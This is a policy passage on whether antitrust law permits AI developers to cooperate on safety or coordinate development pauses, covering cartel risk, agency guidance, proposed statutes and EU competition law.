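Some critics think the companies exaggerate the problem. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing legal routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Felstead agrees that most safety cooperation would probably survive a challenge, and notes that government agencies have limited resources for antitrust investigations. Developers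 have already exchanged threat reports and tested each other's models without an exemption, which supports this view.

Others question the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. That report describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

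A company can consistently ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because it may want permission to cooperate until Congress passes a law. But companies can also use legal uncertainty as an excuse not to cooperate. They could ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a specific safety project, though as of 2025 Felstead knew of no frontier developer that had done so. The department might decline to answer, which would leave the companies more uncertain than before and draw attention to their plans.

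Exempting safety agreements from antitrust law could shelter a cartel. Suppose three developers each plan to spend $5 billion on training next year, and they agree to postpone half of it. Together they would save $7.5 billion that year, while their subscribers might keep paying the same fees. The developers would gain even if the agreement made nobody safer. Cartels and sincere safety agreements both need commitments, monitoring and penalties, so outsiders could not easily tell them apart by structure alone.

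A pause would look less like a cartel agreement if it applied only after a model failed a published test, it ended when the problem was fixed, and outsiders could review the evidence. Those conditions would make it harder for companies to delay a product just because the delay was profitable. Some temptation would remain, because the companies know more than any reviewer about what their models can do.

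In November 2026 a business group asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow down AI should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many thought government guidance would help, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety". Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be trusted to protect the public. At least one would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, and feared a "slippery slope" without either.

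The experts also disagreed about how the law should treat safety. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected to letting agencies and courts excuse harm to competition because of a safety benefit. This expert argued that the engineers' case might forbid it and that officials could later use the same reasoning for other social goals. The Chamber published the answers anonymously and without a vote count, so they show the range of expert opinion better than how common each view is.

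### Guidance, waivers and statutes

The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions asked them to protect safety cooperation between AI developers. The agencies were still working on the new guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

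Reviving the old guidelines unchanged would not help much. They offered "safety zones" to collaborators with a combined market share of 20% or less, and to research projects with at least three independent competitors. An agreement among most of the leading AI developers would probably fail both tests. Felstead therefore proposes new guidelines with a specific safe harbour for AI safety research, or at least a statement that the agencies would apply the rule of reason.

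Guidance is relatively quick to issue and easy to revise, but it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who could still sue. The same would be true of a waiver that amounted only to a promise by federal agencies not to sue, so it would not have stopped the subscribers. A business review letter, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a specific plan, has a similar weakness because the department's stated intention may change.

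| Remedy | What it would do | Protection from private lawsuits | Use for an agreed pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | Explain how federal agencies would judge safety cooperation | None directly | Could say when the rule of reason applies |
| Business review letter | Give the Justice Department's view of one plan | None directly | Useful only if the department approves |
| Broader research law | Ensure the rule of reason and limit damages | Partial | Would need a new exception for pauses |
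| Antitrust exemption | Give companies a legal defence | Strong if they meet its conditions | Depends on the wording |
| Law that requires a pause | Make the pause a legal duty | Strong for conduct the law requires | Covers it directly |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint work. Congress passed the original version in 1984, three years before American chipmakers founded SEMATECH. Under the act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standards bodies, and those that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. In the example of a $500 million loss, this would reduce the expected cost from $30 million to $10 million. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger and are open to review.

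Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. An earlier draft from the Law Reform Institute would exempt cooperation on frontier AI risks from antitrust law. The institute also proposed letting federal agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct, so companies would be protected from large damages but could still be made to end a harmful arrangement.

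Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks went further in July 2026 with an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). It would let companies exchange information in good faith about severe AI risks, such as help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control. Companies could also exchange information to coordinate a delay in developing or releasing AI, if they first told the Attorney General which risk they were addressing and the scope of the delay.

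Under the amendment, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively for a safety purpose, and a company that received information would need internal controls on its use. These conditions make it harder to abuse the exemption by using safety as a cover, but they leave founders with some of the original risk, because a company could still be sued and have to prove its defence. A court might also have to decide whether the wording protects the delay itself or only the discussions about it.

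*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators at one point secured a narrow exemption in the bill. In November, the Chamber's experts were still debating whether Congress should create one.

An American exemption would not protect companies from European law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It allows exceptions when an agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves enough competition. Felstead mentions the European Commission's exemptions for whole categories of agreement as another possible route for safety cooperation. The exemptions for joint research fit shared testing better than a pause, so companies that sell in both markets might need separate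 legal protection in each.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its rivals. Congress would have to choose the thresholds and decide who tests the models, and in June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that Congress would act soon. Guidance could arrive earlier and would be enough for much joint research, but it would help companies that want to pause together far less.
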